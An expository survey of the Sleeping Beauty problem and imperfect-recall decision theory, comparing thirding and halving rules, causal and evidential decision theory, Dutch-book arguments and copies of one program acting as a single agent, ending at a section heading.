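David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday. She already knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Each of the two tails wakings has probability 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out one of them, and the probability of heads rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Lewis accepted this even for a fair coin that has yet to be tossed.

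Other halvers, as supporters of 1/2 are known, think that Beauty should say 1/2 both before and after she learns the day.

| View | Probability of heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Single halving (Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halving | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the three wakings have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the ordinary rule for conditional probability gives the odd 2/3 on Monday. To avoid this result, double halvers have to say that learning what day it is does not work like learning an ordinary fact. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, proposed a "hybrid" model that appears to break the ordinary rule in this way. According to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, most published work on the problem supports thirding.

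### The general rules

Conitzer (2015) stresses in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that thirding and halving are methods of calculation, which can give numbers other than 1/3 and 1/2 in other problems. Applying them to any tree requires the agent's policy, which fixes the probability P(h) of reaching each node h and the probability P(z) of each complete path z.

Generalised thirding (GT) weights each node by how often the agent visits it:

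probability of being at node h = P(h) / (sum of P(h′) over all nodes h′ in the information set)

The sum in the denominator is the expected number of visits to the information set. Under absentmindedness it can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the formula only looks like Bayes' rule.

Generalised double halving (GDH) starts from paths. If path z visits the information set at least once, then

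probability of being on path z = P(z) / (probability of visiting the information set at least once)

The agent assigns probability 0 to paths that never visit the set, then divides the probability of each remaining path equally among the nodes of the set that lie on it.

Piccione and Rubinstein's version of the Beauty tree shows the difference. A fair coin leads either to a single node on the left or to a node on the right that may be followed by a second.

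```
          --- Left (1/2) ----> node A ---> end
 coin toss
          --- Right (1/2) ---> node B ---Continue---> node C ---> end

 (A, B and C belong to one information set)
```

If the agent always continues, it reaches each node with probability 1/2, and the expected number of visits is 3/2. GT therefore assigns each node a probability of (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. Under GDH, the left and right paths each have a probability of 1/2, and both visit the set. Node A gets all of the left path's 1/2, while B and C split the right path's 1/2 and get 1/4 each.

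If the agent continues only half the time and otherwise stops at B, the three nodes have probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 under GT, and 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8 under GDH. Under GT, the agent's policy affects how likely it thinks the coin landed left, because continuing more often produces more visits on the right. Under GDH, that probability stays at 1/2. The driver's figure of 3/5 comes from GT, and the figure of 2/3 comes from GDH.

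Generalised single halving (GSH) also counts the agent's nodes outside the information set. The agent reasons as if its present moment were drawn at random from all its waking moments on the actual path. To compare the three rules, let n(z) be the number of times path z visits the information set, and N(z) the total number of the agent's nodes on that path. Each rule gives every path a weight, and a path's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

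| Rule | Weight of path z | Corresponding assumption in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| GT | P(z) × n(z) | Self-indication |
| GDH | P(z) if n(z) is at least 1, otherwise 0 | Self-sampling, smallest reference class |
| GSH | P(z) × n(z)/N(z) | Self-sampling, larger reference class |

When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her information set contains one node on each path. The heads path has one waking in total, so GSH gives its node a weight of 1/2 × 1/1. The tails path has two, so its node gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/2. Heads therefore has a probability of 2/3, as Lewis said.

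The last column of the table follows *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. Bostrom's self-indication assumption is that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. His self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers who actually exist, which he calls the reference class. Both assumptions also apply to the moments of one person's life, and to cases where chance decides how many people there are. The smallest reference class contains only moments that feel exactly like this one. A random pick from it is certain to be such a moment, so each path that contains one keeps its probability, as in GDH. A larger class includes moments that the agent could tell apart from the present one, such as a Tuesday waking for someone who knows it is Monday. The chance of picking a moment like the present one is then n(z)/N(z),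 as in GSH.

### Where the rules agree

Without absentmindedness, no path passes through the information set twice, so n(z) is always 0 or 1. Multiplying P(z) by n(z) is therefore the same as keeping the paths that visit the set and dropping the rest, and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit. GT and GDH then give identical answers, as Tewolde and colleagues prove for every such tree. For example, the card guesser gives red a probability of 3/4 under both rules, as does someone who has looked at the card and forgotten its colour.

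GSH can differ from both even when the agent forgets nothing. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* gives the example of a game that lasts one round or two, depending on a fair coin. A player who knows that this is the first round should presumably expect a second with probability 1/2. GSH gives 1/3, because the first round is only half of a two-round game. This matches Lewis's answer for Monday, but the player here has not been drugged, so Lewis's supporters cannot attribute the odd result to Beauty's memory loss.

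### Counting wakings

The simplest argument for thirding is about frequencies. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, they would wake Beauty about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails, so about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Piccione and Rubinstein justify GT this way, and Elga thinks the argument holds even if the experiment happens only once.

Halvers can accept these numbers and point out that the coin still landed heads in half of the experiments. The frequency argument assumes that Beauty's belief should match the share of wakings rather than the share of experiments, which is the point in dispute. Piccione and Rubinstein instead justify GDH by starting from the probability of the random events that determine a path. They argue that the agent should divide this probability among the visits on the path, without increasing it because there are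 several.

Elga's own argument does not depend on counting, so it is harder for halvers to answer. Single halvers have to reject his claim that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. Double halvers accept the claim, but deny it implies that, before she knew the day, she should have considered a Monday waking after heads and a Monday waking after tails equally likely.

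### Whether waking is news

The best argument for halving is that Beauty learns nothing about the coin. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) puts it in terms of Bayes' theorem:

P(heads | wake) = P(wake | heads) × P(heads) / P(wake) = (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2

For this formula to give 1/3, P(wake | heads) would have to be two thirds of P(wake), and therefore less than 1. That seems to mean that Beauty might sleep through the whole experiment after heads, which contradicts the set-up.

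Thirders can reply that "wake" has two meanings. Beauty is certain to wake at some point, but she is not certain to be awake on a given day. Take a day that is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday. The probability that she is awake on it is 1/2 after heads and 3/4 overall. Since 1/2 is two thirds of 3/4, learning that she is awake lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein derive GT in the same way. Two results of the coin and two times make four equally likely combinations. An agent in the information set can rule out the second time after Left, which leaves three combinations with probability 1/3 each.

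*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes the same point with an outsider, Prince Probability, who lowers his probability of heads to 1/3 when he meets Beauty awake. If he is equally likely to come on either day, finding her awake rules out Tuesday after heads, as in the calculation above. The paper argues that being awake is relevant news for Beauty as well. It also argues that the philosopher Roger White used the wrong evidence in his argument for 1/2, which considers a version where each planned waking succeeds only with some probability c. If Beauty's evidence is that she wakes at least once, as White assumed, the probability of heads is 1/(3 − c), which is 2/5 when c is 1/2 and reaches 1/2 when waking is certain. If her evidence is that she is awake now, as the paper holds, the probability is 1/3 for every c.

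Elga defended 1/3 without claiming that Beauty receives new information, which he defined as evidence that rules out some way the whole world might be. Waking rules out none. He argued that her position in time becomes relevant to the coin when she wakes. On Sunday, the probability of heads is the same whether the time is 1:01 or 1:02. When she wakes, it is 1/2 if the day is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, so her overall probability must be a weighted average of the two. This explains how her belief can change, but it does not by itself refute Lewis, who also takes a weighted average but uses 2/3 for Monday and 0 for Tuesday.

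Other thirders have looked for a version in which Beauty clearly learns something. Cian Dorr imagined that the researchers wake her on both days however the coin lands, but give her a weaker drug after heads, so that on Tuesday her memory of Monday returns after a minute. On waking, she should think all four combinations of coin and day equally likely. If a minute passes and no memory returns, she can rule out Tuesday after heads, which leaves heads with a probability of 1/3. Darren Bradley objected that this Beauty could have discovered that it was Tuesday after heads, whereas the original Beauty sleeps through that day and can never discover it.

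Ackermans removes this difference by giving Beauty a dream early on both mornings, in which she knows that she is dreaming and can reason clearly. Her evidence about the coin is the same as on Sunday, so she gives heads a probability of 1/2. She cannot tell which day it is, so part of that 1/2 belongs to Tuesday after heads. The rest, x, is the probability of Monday after heads. When the researchers wake her, she rules out Tuesday after heads, and the probability of heads becomes x/(x + 1/2). This is less than 1/2 because x is less than 1/2. If she considered the two days equally likely in the dream, whichever way the coin landed, x is 1/4 and the probability of heads becomes 1/3.

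A halver might say that Beauty should not update in the ordinary way on evidence whose opposite she could never have observed. Ackermans replies with an example in which someone knows that it is June but not which day. A coin is tossed, and if it lands heads on any day except 1 June, the person dies within five seconds. Someone still alive after five seconds should be nearly certain that the coin landed tails. The ordinary rule gives heads a probability of 1/31, but the rule that would support single halving leaves it at 1/2.

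Single halvers can still insist that the original Beauty does not dream, but then they have to explain why a dream that tells her nothing about the coin should change her later beliefs. Double halvers can resist this argument more easily, since they already reject the ordinary rule for learning about one's position in time.

### Two coins

Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) argues against double halving. In its example, researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday, again erasing her memory of Monday. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without telling her which coin she is seeing. If she sees heads, how likely is it that both coins landed the same way?

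The answer should be 1/2, because seeing one fair coin gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. But GDH gives 1/3. Seeing heads rules out only the case of two tails, and the coins match in one of the three remaining cases, which are equally likely. GDH also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. GT gives 1/2, because two of the four possible wakings at which she sees heads belong to the case of two heads.

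The result gets worse for GDH if, a little later, the researchers tell Beauty what day it is. Whichever day it is, two cases remain and GDH then gives 1/2. So she assigns probability 1/3 while knowing that she will soon assign 1/2, although nobody will put her to sleep or interfere with her memory in between. This violates Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says that someone who is certain what they will rationally believe later should believe it already. Conitzer notes that this principle is one of the main reasons for being a halver.

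GSH gives the right answer here. If both coins land heads, both of Beauty's wakings fit what she sees, and if only one does, half of them fit. Two heads therefore gets weight 1/4 and each of the two mixed outcomes gets 1/8, so the probability that the coins match is 1/2. But suppose the researchers let her sleep through any day whose coin lands tails. GSH then gives 1/3, although nothing has changed about the days on which she sees heads. GT gives 1/2 in both versions.

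Thirders have their own difficulty with the reflection principle. On Sunday, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 while knowing that she will give it 1/3 on Monday. Elga accepted this and concluded that the principle has exceptions. Conitzer doubts that this is a real violation, because the example singles out Monday, which Beauty cannot distinguish from Tuesday. If she could notice in her sleep on Tuesday that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of heads, and that possibility balances the lower probability she gives heads when awake.

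## Whether one choice counts for every node

An agent needs more than the probability of each node to decide what to do. The driver at the exit also had to assume either that a change of mind would affect only this exit or that it would also change the choice at the other one. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) turn these two assumptions into general rules. CDT evaluates an act by what it causes, and EDT by what it is evidence for. Philosophers usually illustrate the difference with Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, but the theories also differ when an agent meets one information set twice.

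### Two kinds of deviation

Suppose an agent has been following some policy and now considers a different action. A CDT deviation changes the action at the current node only. Acting differently now cannot change what the agent did on an earlier visit, and if the agent will forget the change, it cannot affect what the agent does on a later one. An EDT deviation changes the action at every node of the information set, past and future. The nodes look the same to the agent, so deviating at one is evidence that it deviates at the others.

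A CDT deviation can produce behaviour that no policy allows. For example, a driver who continues for certain at the current exit but with probability 2/3 at the other is using two rules in one information set. An EDT deviation always results in another policy the agent could have chosen at the start.

Tewolde and colleagues combine each kind of deviation with one of the belief rules. For CDT they use generalised thirding (GT), which weights each node by how often the agent visits it:

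CDT value of action a = sum over nodes h in the set of [ GT probability of h × expected payoff of taking a at h and following the policy afterwards ]

For EDT they use generalised double halving (GDH), which weights each path by its probability if it visits the set at all. The agent compares whole sets of action probabilities, written q here, because the new rule governs every draw it makes in the information set:

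EDT value of q = sum over ends z of [ GDH probability of the path to z if the agent uses q throughout the set × payoff at z ]

A policy is a (CDT, GT) equilibrium if, at every information set the agent may reach, it uses only actions with the highest CDT value. It is an (EDT, GDH) equilibrium if, at every such set, no other probabilities over actions have a higher EDT value than the policy's own. (CDT, GT) equilibrium is a newer name for Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself approach. CDT and EDT disagree only about other visits to the same information set, so they agree if no path visits a set twice. GT and GDH also agree in that case, so the two kinds of equilibrium are the same.

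### Why each theory needs its own beliefs

To see the reason for these pairings, suppose Beauty can take the same bet at every waking. Let P be the probability of a course of events, N the number of wakings in it, and X her gain from the bet at each waking. On Sunday, the expected gain from always accepting is the sum of P × N × X over all courses of events. The philosopher Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that two combinations of belief and decision theory reproduce this sum when Beauty wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains that this is because the number of wakings has to enter the calculation exactly once.

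| Combination | Weight in her beliefs | Gain she counts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | P × N | X | P × N × X |
| EDT with GDH | P | N × X | P × N × X |
| CDT with GDH | P | X | P × X |
| EDT with GT | P × N | N × X | P × N² × X |

A thirder has already given more weight to courses of events with many wakings, so she should count only the present bet. A double halver has not, so she has to count every bet. (GT weights add up to more than 1 here, but dividing them by their sum does not affect whether a bet looks good.)

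In the driver's problem, the choice at one exit also affects whether there is a second visit, so the argument needs more steps. Nothing the agent does inside an information set can affect whether it gets there, so the probability of visiting the set at least once is the same for every q, and so is the probability of each path that never visits it. The value that EDT with GDH assigns to q is therefore the ex ante expected utility minus a constant, divided by another constant. Any q that maximises one also maximises the other, as long as the agent keeps to its policy at all other information sets.

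The driver is certain to reach an exit, so the two constants are 0 and 1. The EDT value of continuing with probability c is therefore 4c − 3c², the same as in the bar, so neither the plan nor its value changes at the exit. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that the paradox arises for thirders but not for halvers. This is right if the halver also takes the new policy to cover both exits. But a halver who changes only the present action would rather continue than follow the plan, as Piccione and Rubinstein found.

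For CDT with GT, the link to ex ante utility is its slope. Treat the probability of each action as a separate variable, and raise the probability of action a by a tiny amount ε at every node of the set. Almost all the effect comes from cases in which the change alters the action at a single visit, because the probability that it alters two is of order ε². So the total effect is, to a very close approximation, the sum of the effects at each node with the other nodes left as they were. At node h this effect is ε times the probability of reaching h, times the expected payoff of taking a there. GT divides the probabilities of reaching the nodes by the expected number of visits, so multiplying by that number restores them:

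slope of U in the probability of a = expected number of visits × CDT value of a

For the driver, let c and e be the probabilities of Continue and Exit, so that U = 4ce + c². The partial derivative of U is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At the best policy, c is 2/3 and e is 1/3, so both derivatives are 8/3. Dividing by the expected number of visits, 5/3, gives each action a CDT value of 8/5, as in the earlier calculation at the exit.

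At an ex ante optimal policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise expected utility, so every action the policy uses has a slope at least as large as any alternative's. Dividing every slope by the same number of visits does not change their order, so a causal thirder has no reason to deviate. An ex ante optimal policy therefore always passes Piccione and Rubinstein's multiself test. A causal thirder judges deviations by the tangent to the utility curve at the current policy, while an evidential double halver judges them by the whole curve.

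### Which policies survive

These two results put the three standards in order. Every ex ante optimal policy is an (EDT, GDH) equilibrium, because if no change improves a policy, no change at a single information set does. Every (EDT, GDH) equilibrium is a (CDT, GT) equilibrium, because if no change at an information set raises expected utility, no small change does either. Tewolde and colleagues credit this order to *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, a 2022 working paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. "De se" choice is choice from the agent's own position inside the tree, and the answer to the title's question is a qualified yes. An agent that reasons at each node by either matched pair can always keep to the best plan, but it may also keep to a worse one.

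An example from Tewolde and colleagues shows that the order does not run the other way.

```
         --- L ---> node 2 --- R ------> node 3:  X pays 5, Y pays 0
        |              |
        |               --- L or C ---> 0
        |
 node 1 --- C ---> node 4:  X pays 0, Y pays 0
        |
         --- R ---> node 5:  X pays 0, Y pays 1

 (nodes 1 and 2 form one information set; nodes 3, 4 and 5 form another)
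```

The agent gets 5 for the sequence L, R, X and 1 for the sequence R, Y. If l and r are the probabilities of L and R in the first set, and x and y those of X and Y in the second, then U = 5lrx + ry.

| Policy | Expected utility | (CDT, GT) equilibrium | (EDT, GDH) equilibrium | Ex ante optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
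| L or R with probability ½ each, then X | 5/4 | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that always plays C and X cannot gain by changing one action. If it switches to L at node 1, it will still play C at node 2 and get 0. If it switches to R, it will still play X and get 0. To get 5 it would have to play L at one node and R at the other, which takes two deviations. An EDT deviation changes the choice at both nodes at once, so the agent can toss a fair coin between L and R at each node and get 5/4 on average. An evidential agent that considered only pure actions would miss this improvement, because always L, always C and always R all give 0 when X follows.

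The evidential agent also gets stuck at the policy of R followed by Y. Given Y, the best choice in the first set is R, and given R, the best choice in the second set is Y. The agent would have to change its behaviour in both sets to reach 5/4, but an EDT deviation changes it in only one. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to a team whose members each control one information set and all receive the same payoff. This problem cannot arise with only one information set, so every (EDT, GDH) equilibrium is ex ante optimal in that case.

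(CDT, GT) equilibria can have low payoffs even with one information set. In a game that Conitzer calls Three Awakenings, researchers wake Beauty on three days, each time with no memory of the other awakenings, and she presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, $0 if twice and $100 if three times. If she presses Right with probability p each time, her expected payoff is 200 + 300p − 1200p² + 800p³. This is highest, at about $221, when p is about 0.15. Always pressing Right earns only $100, but it is also a (CDT, GT) equilibrium, because switching to Left on one day would reduce that to $0. A third equilibrium, with p of about 0.85, is the worst possible policy and has an expected payoff of about $79. It is an equilibrium because the slope of the expected payoff is zero there, which makes a causal thirder indifferent between the two buttons.

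A single agent that can randomise always has both kinds of equilibrium, since a best policy always exists. A driver who must either exit with certainty or continue with certainty has no (CDT, GT) equilibrium, and keeps switching between the two choices as described earlier. An evidential driver under the same restriction compares 0 for always exiting with 1 for always continuing, and continues. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, acknowledge that their version of CDT works badly without randomisation.

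With several players, the order gives no such guarantee. The counterpart of the ex ante optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forgetful footballer who chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, and can score only if the two choices match. If she tosses a coin each time, she would do better to plan on one side, but if she favours one side, the goalkeeper will cover it, so no pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues proved that equilibria in the style of the modified multiself approach always exist, even in games with many players.

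### Mismatched pairs

The driver's problem also shows what happens when an agent combines a decision theory with the wrong beliefs. Under GDH, a driver who continues with probability c assigns probability 1 − c/2 to being at the first exit. A causal driver with this belief is content only when c is about 0.74. An evidential driver who uses GT weights each path by its number of exits, so the value of continuing with probability c is (8c − 6c²)/(1 + c), which is highest when c is about 0.53.

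| Combination | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT with GDH | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT with GDH | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with GT | 0.53 | 1.28 |

These losses are small, but simple bets can produce much larger ones. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can take a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A causal double halver gives each result a probability of ½ and counts only the present bet, so she expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But she takes the bet once after heads and twice after tails, so on average she loses 45 cents per experiment (½ × $1.10 − ½ × $2 = −$0.45). The bet is a money pump, because a bookmaker could repeat the experiment and keep collecting. A causal thirder expects to lose 30 cents on the present bet and refuses. An evidential double halver counts both losing bets, expects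 to lose 45 cents, and also refuses.

An evidential thirder also refuses this bet, but she makes the opposite mistake in an example from Conitzer. Pressing Left pays 5 at a waking after heads, pressing Right pays 2 at each waking after tails, and the wrong button pays nothing. On average, always pressing Left yields 5/2 and always pressing Right yields 2. The evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she presses Right. She counts the second waking twice, since it raises her probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and also doubles the payoff after tails.

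### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. Philosophers treat accepting such bets as a sign that something is wrong with the agent's beliefs or its way of choosing. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halvers. Conitzer describes it as follows.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: bet on tails | −15 | +15 |
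| Monday: bet on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday: bet on heads | no waking | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Everyone agrees that the Sunday bet is fair. A causal halver also considers the bet on heads fair whenever she wakes, so she will accept all the bets if the odds on each improve slightly.

Kai Draper and Joel Pust replied in 2008 that an evidential halver escapes by refusing the bet on heads. When she wakes, she reasons that if the coin landed tails she will lose 10 twice, so the bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5. Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that an evidential agent would calculate this way.

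Draper and Pust proposed another book, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering a bet. A single halver, who follows Lewis, then gives heads a probability of 2/3. She will risk 20 to win 10 on heads, and this bet and the Sunday bet together lose her 5 whichever way the coin landed. Only one bet follows the announcement, so EDT does not help her. A double halver still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Monday and refuses the bet.

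Briggs then proved that causal thirders and evidential halvers are both immune to Dutch books, provided that Beauty has the same information at every waking. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* reports that Briggs also constructed a Dutch book against evidential thirders. Their double counting makes such a book easy to find. Suppose a bet offered at each waking wins 1 on tails and loses 3 on heads. An evidential thirder values accepting at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3, so she accepts. If she has also accepted a Sunday bet that wins 2.60 on heads and loses 2.50 on tails, she loses 0.40 in total after heads and 0.50 after tails.

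The bookmaker must not know more than Beauty does. Hitchcock illustrated this with an unfair book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for a ticket worth 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only if the bookmaker doesn't sell her another tails ticket on Tuesday, so he has to know what day it is. If Beauty knows that the offer comes only on Mondays, she can infer the day from the offer, so she lowers her probability of tails to ½ and refuses. Hitchcock's own book against halvers meets this requirement, because a bookmaker who slept and forgot along with Beauty could still offer every bet in it.

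*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* uses these results to defend halving with EDT. It considers a version of Hitchcock's waking bet in which the bookmaker adds ε to each result. A causal halver accepts for any positive ε. But if she foresees this on Sunday, she should want to avoid the offer unless ε is more than 10/3, since otherwise she will lose on average. An evidential halver has no such conflict, because she can refuse a bad bet whether tails means two wakings or a hundred.

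Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that all these arguments depend on the mistaken assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. A gambler who does that may stake everything on a favourable bet and eventually go broke. Abramowitz instead has Beauty follow a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, and finds that this strategy is the same on Sunday as on waking. A thirder is then immune to Dutch books over time, while a halver remains vulnerable.

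### Rooms that differ only in colour

Briggs's proof does not cover cases in which Beauty's information differs between wakings. Conitzer uses this gap to construct a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halvers or thirders. In the example, researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

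| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9, +9 | +9, +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so everyone accepts it. When Beauty wakes in a white room, three of the four columns remain possible, each with one white waking. Halvers and thirders therefore both give each column a probability of 1/3. A causal agent values the bet offered at this waking at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it.

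An evidential agent in a white room reasons that if she accepts the bet, she would surely accept in a black room too, since the rooms differ only in colour. In two of the three remaining columns she also visits a black room and wins 9 there. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, and so she always loses 2. Her mistake comes from a biased selection of cases. She counts the wins from accepting in black rooms but leaves out the loss of 24 in the last column, which she ruled out when she saw white walls.

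Tewolde and colleagues' definition of an EDT deviation avoids this trap because it leaves behaviour at other information sets unchanged. Conitzer considers this restriction unreasonable as an account of evidence. If we see someone being kind to a person on their left, we expect them to be kind to people on their right too. Beauty might use separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms, but a brain scan might equally have shown that colour makes no difference to her decisions, and one case like the latter is enough for the Dutch book to succeed.

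This objection leaves the mathematics of (EDT, GDH) equilibria intact, but it weakens the case that they represent EDT. GDH corrects for the extra weight that EDT gives to nodes the agent cannot tell apart, but it doesn't adjust for nodes that the agent can tell apart and would still treat alike. A causal thirder needs no such adjustment, because she counts only the node she is at.

### Bad bets and bad beliefs

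The outcome of a bet depends on both beliefs and decision theory, so we cannot tell from a loss alone which is at fault. In 2013 James Shaw devised a game that seems to count against thirding. After heads, Beauty wakes once and receives $400 for pressing Left or $200 for pressing Right. After tails, she wakes four times and receives $100 in total if she always presses Left or $200 in total if she always presses Right. If she mixes the two, she receives $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right that day. Shaw does not let her randomise, and she is sure that her other presses are all alike.

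A causal thirder gives heads a probability of 1/5. If she presses Left at the other wakings, Left is now worth $160 and Right $180. If she presses Right at the others, Left is worth $180 and Right $200. So she presses Right every time and earns $200, although always pressing Left would earn $250 on average.

Conitzer replied with Three Awakenings, an example with no coin. If Beauty cannot randomise and is sure that her other two presses match, pressing Right earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button she presses on the other days. She therefore presses Right three times and earns $100, when pressing Left three times would have earned $200. Nobody disputes her beliefs, since each day obviously has a probability of 1/3. She earns less because she cannot coordinate with herself on the other days.

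The ban on randomising matters in both games. In Shaw's game, a Beauty who can randomise does best by pressing Right about 9% of the time, which earns about $252. By the general theorem, this is a (CDT, GT) equilibrium. Banning randomisation removes the good equilibrium and leaves only the bad one.

A mistaken belief can even help. Conitzer adds a biased coin to Three Awakenings. The game is unchanged with probability 99%, and with probability 1% Beauty instead gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she has the probabilities right, she presses Right every time and averages $99. If she mistakenly swaps them, she thinks the rare game is almost certain, so she presses Left every time and averages $201.

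*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* draws a similar comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma. You and your clone can each open a box, and opening yours is better for you whatever the clone does. If you both open your boxes, you expect to lose $10, and if neither of you does, you lose nothing. CDT recommends opening the box and EDT recommends leaving it shut, even though followers of the two theories have the same beliefs about what the clone will do.

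Conitzer therefore looks for games in which coordination cannot matter. In an additive game, the coin alone determines how often Beauty wakes and what she knows each time, and her total payoff is the sum of a separate amount for each waking. Conitzer proves that a causal thirder maximises her ex ante expected payoff in every additive game. Each waking contributes to that payoff in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it, and GT gives wakings in the same information set those relative weights. A causal thirder cannot fall for a Dutch book whose bets form an additive game, because she could earn 0 by refusing them all. A causal halver gives too little weight to each of several wakings on the same path, so in some additive games she does not maximise her expected payoff.

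This is the best betting argument for thirding, but it assumes CDT, and Conitzer does not think it settles the matter. A committed halver can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should act on her present beliefs and need not care whether her choices would have seemed best on Sunday. To block this reply, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about the next few moments and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate. She would not care about her other wakings or what her choice reveals about them, so her choices should directly reflect her beliefs. But Conitzer doubts that we would learn much more about what she should believe from this case than from the original puzzle.

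## Copies of one agent

Sleeping Beauty's wakings all happen to one person, so only an artificial story, like Conitzer's chocolate example, makes her indifferent at one waking to what happens at the others. Such indifference is common among copies of a program. Two copies may run at the same time for different owners, and neither has to value the other's payoff. Copies that share a goal, however, can be modeled with the same kind of tree as a forgetful agent. Tewolde and colleagues find it useful to treat all instances of one source code as a single agent, even when different people deploy them in different contexts.

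Copies that run the same program and observe the same things have the same probability of each action, so they all follow one policy. If they act simultaneously, as with the recommendation system on many phones, the tree can show their decisions in any order. With two copies, one copy's decision comes first in the tree, and the other copy has a node for each action the first might have taken.

```
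          --- Left ----> copy 2 --- Left ----> 0
         |                  |
         |                   --- Right ---> 1
 copy 1
         |
          --- Right ---> copy 2 --- Left ----> 1
                            |
                             --- Right ---> 0

 (all three nodes belong to one information set)
```

Copy 2's nodes are in the same information set because copy 2 has not seen what copy 1 did. Copy 1's node is also in that set because neither copy knows which one it is. Every path therefore passes through the set twice, which meets the formal definition of absentmindedness even though neither copy has forgotten anything.

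### Two copies that must act differently

In this tree the copies earn 1 if they act differently and 0 if they act alike. A program that always goes Left, or always goes Right, earns 0. If each copy goes Left with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The program therefore does best by tossing a fair coin in each copy, which earns ½ on average.

A causal copy takes the other copy's behaviour as given. If the other goes Left with probability p, Left is worth 1 − p and Right is worth p. A copy whose program always goes Left would rather go Right, and so would one whose program goes Left 60% of the time. Only at p = ½ does neither copy want to change. An evidential copy assumes that the other makes the same change, so it values going Left with a new probability q at 2q(1 − q), whatever the present policy is. Switching from always Left to always Right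 gains it nothing, but switching to a fair coin gains ½. Both theories therefore accept only p = ½. Thirders and halvers agree here, because every path contains exactly two nodes of the set and each copy gives itself a probability of ½ of being copy 1.

The two coins must be separate, because copies with the same random seed always act alike and earn 0. An evidential copy that knows about the shared seed values every option at 0. Before seeing its own draw, a causal copy following the even policy still thinks the other copy is equally likely to take either action, so it values each action at ½ even though it will earn 0.

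A private label changes the answer more than a coin does. If the operator numbers the copies 1 and 2 and lets each read its own number, the information set splits in two, and the policy "1 goes Left, 2 goes Right" earns 1 every time. The operator has to assign the numbers as a pair. If each copy independently drew a random number, however long, any rule for turning numbers into actions would make each copy go Left with the same probability p, and the copies would choose different actions at most half the time.

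Once the copies have labels, no path visits an information set twice, so CDT and EDT agree. But both theories also allow an inferior policy, in which each labelled copy tosses a fair coin. If copy 2 tosses a coin, the average payoff is ½ whatever copy 1 does.

### Teams that share a policy

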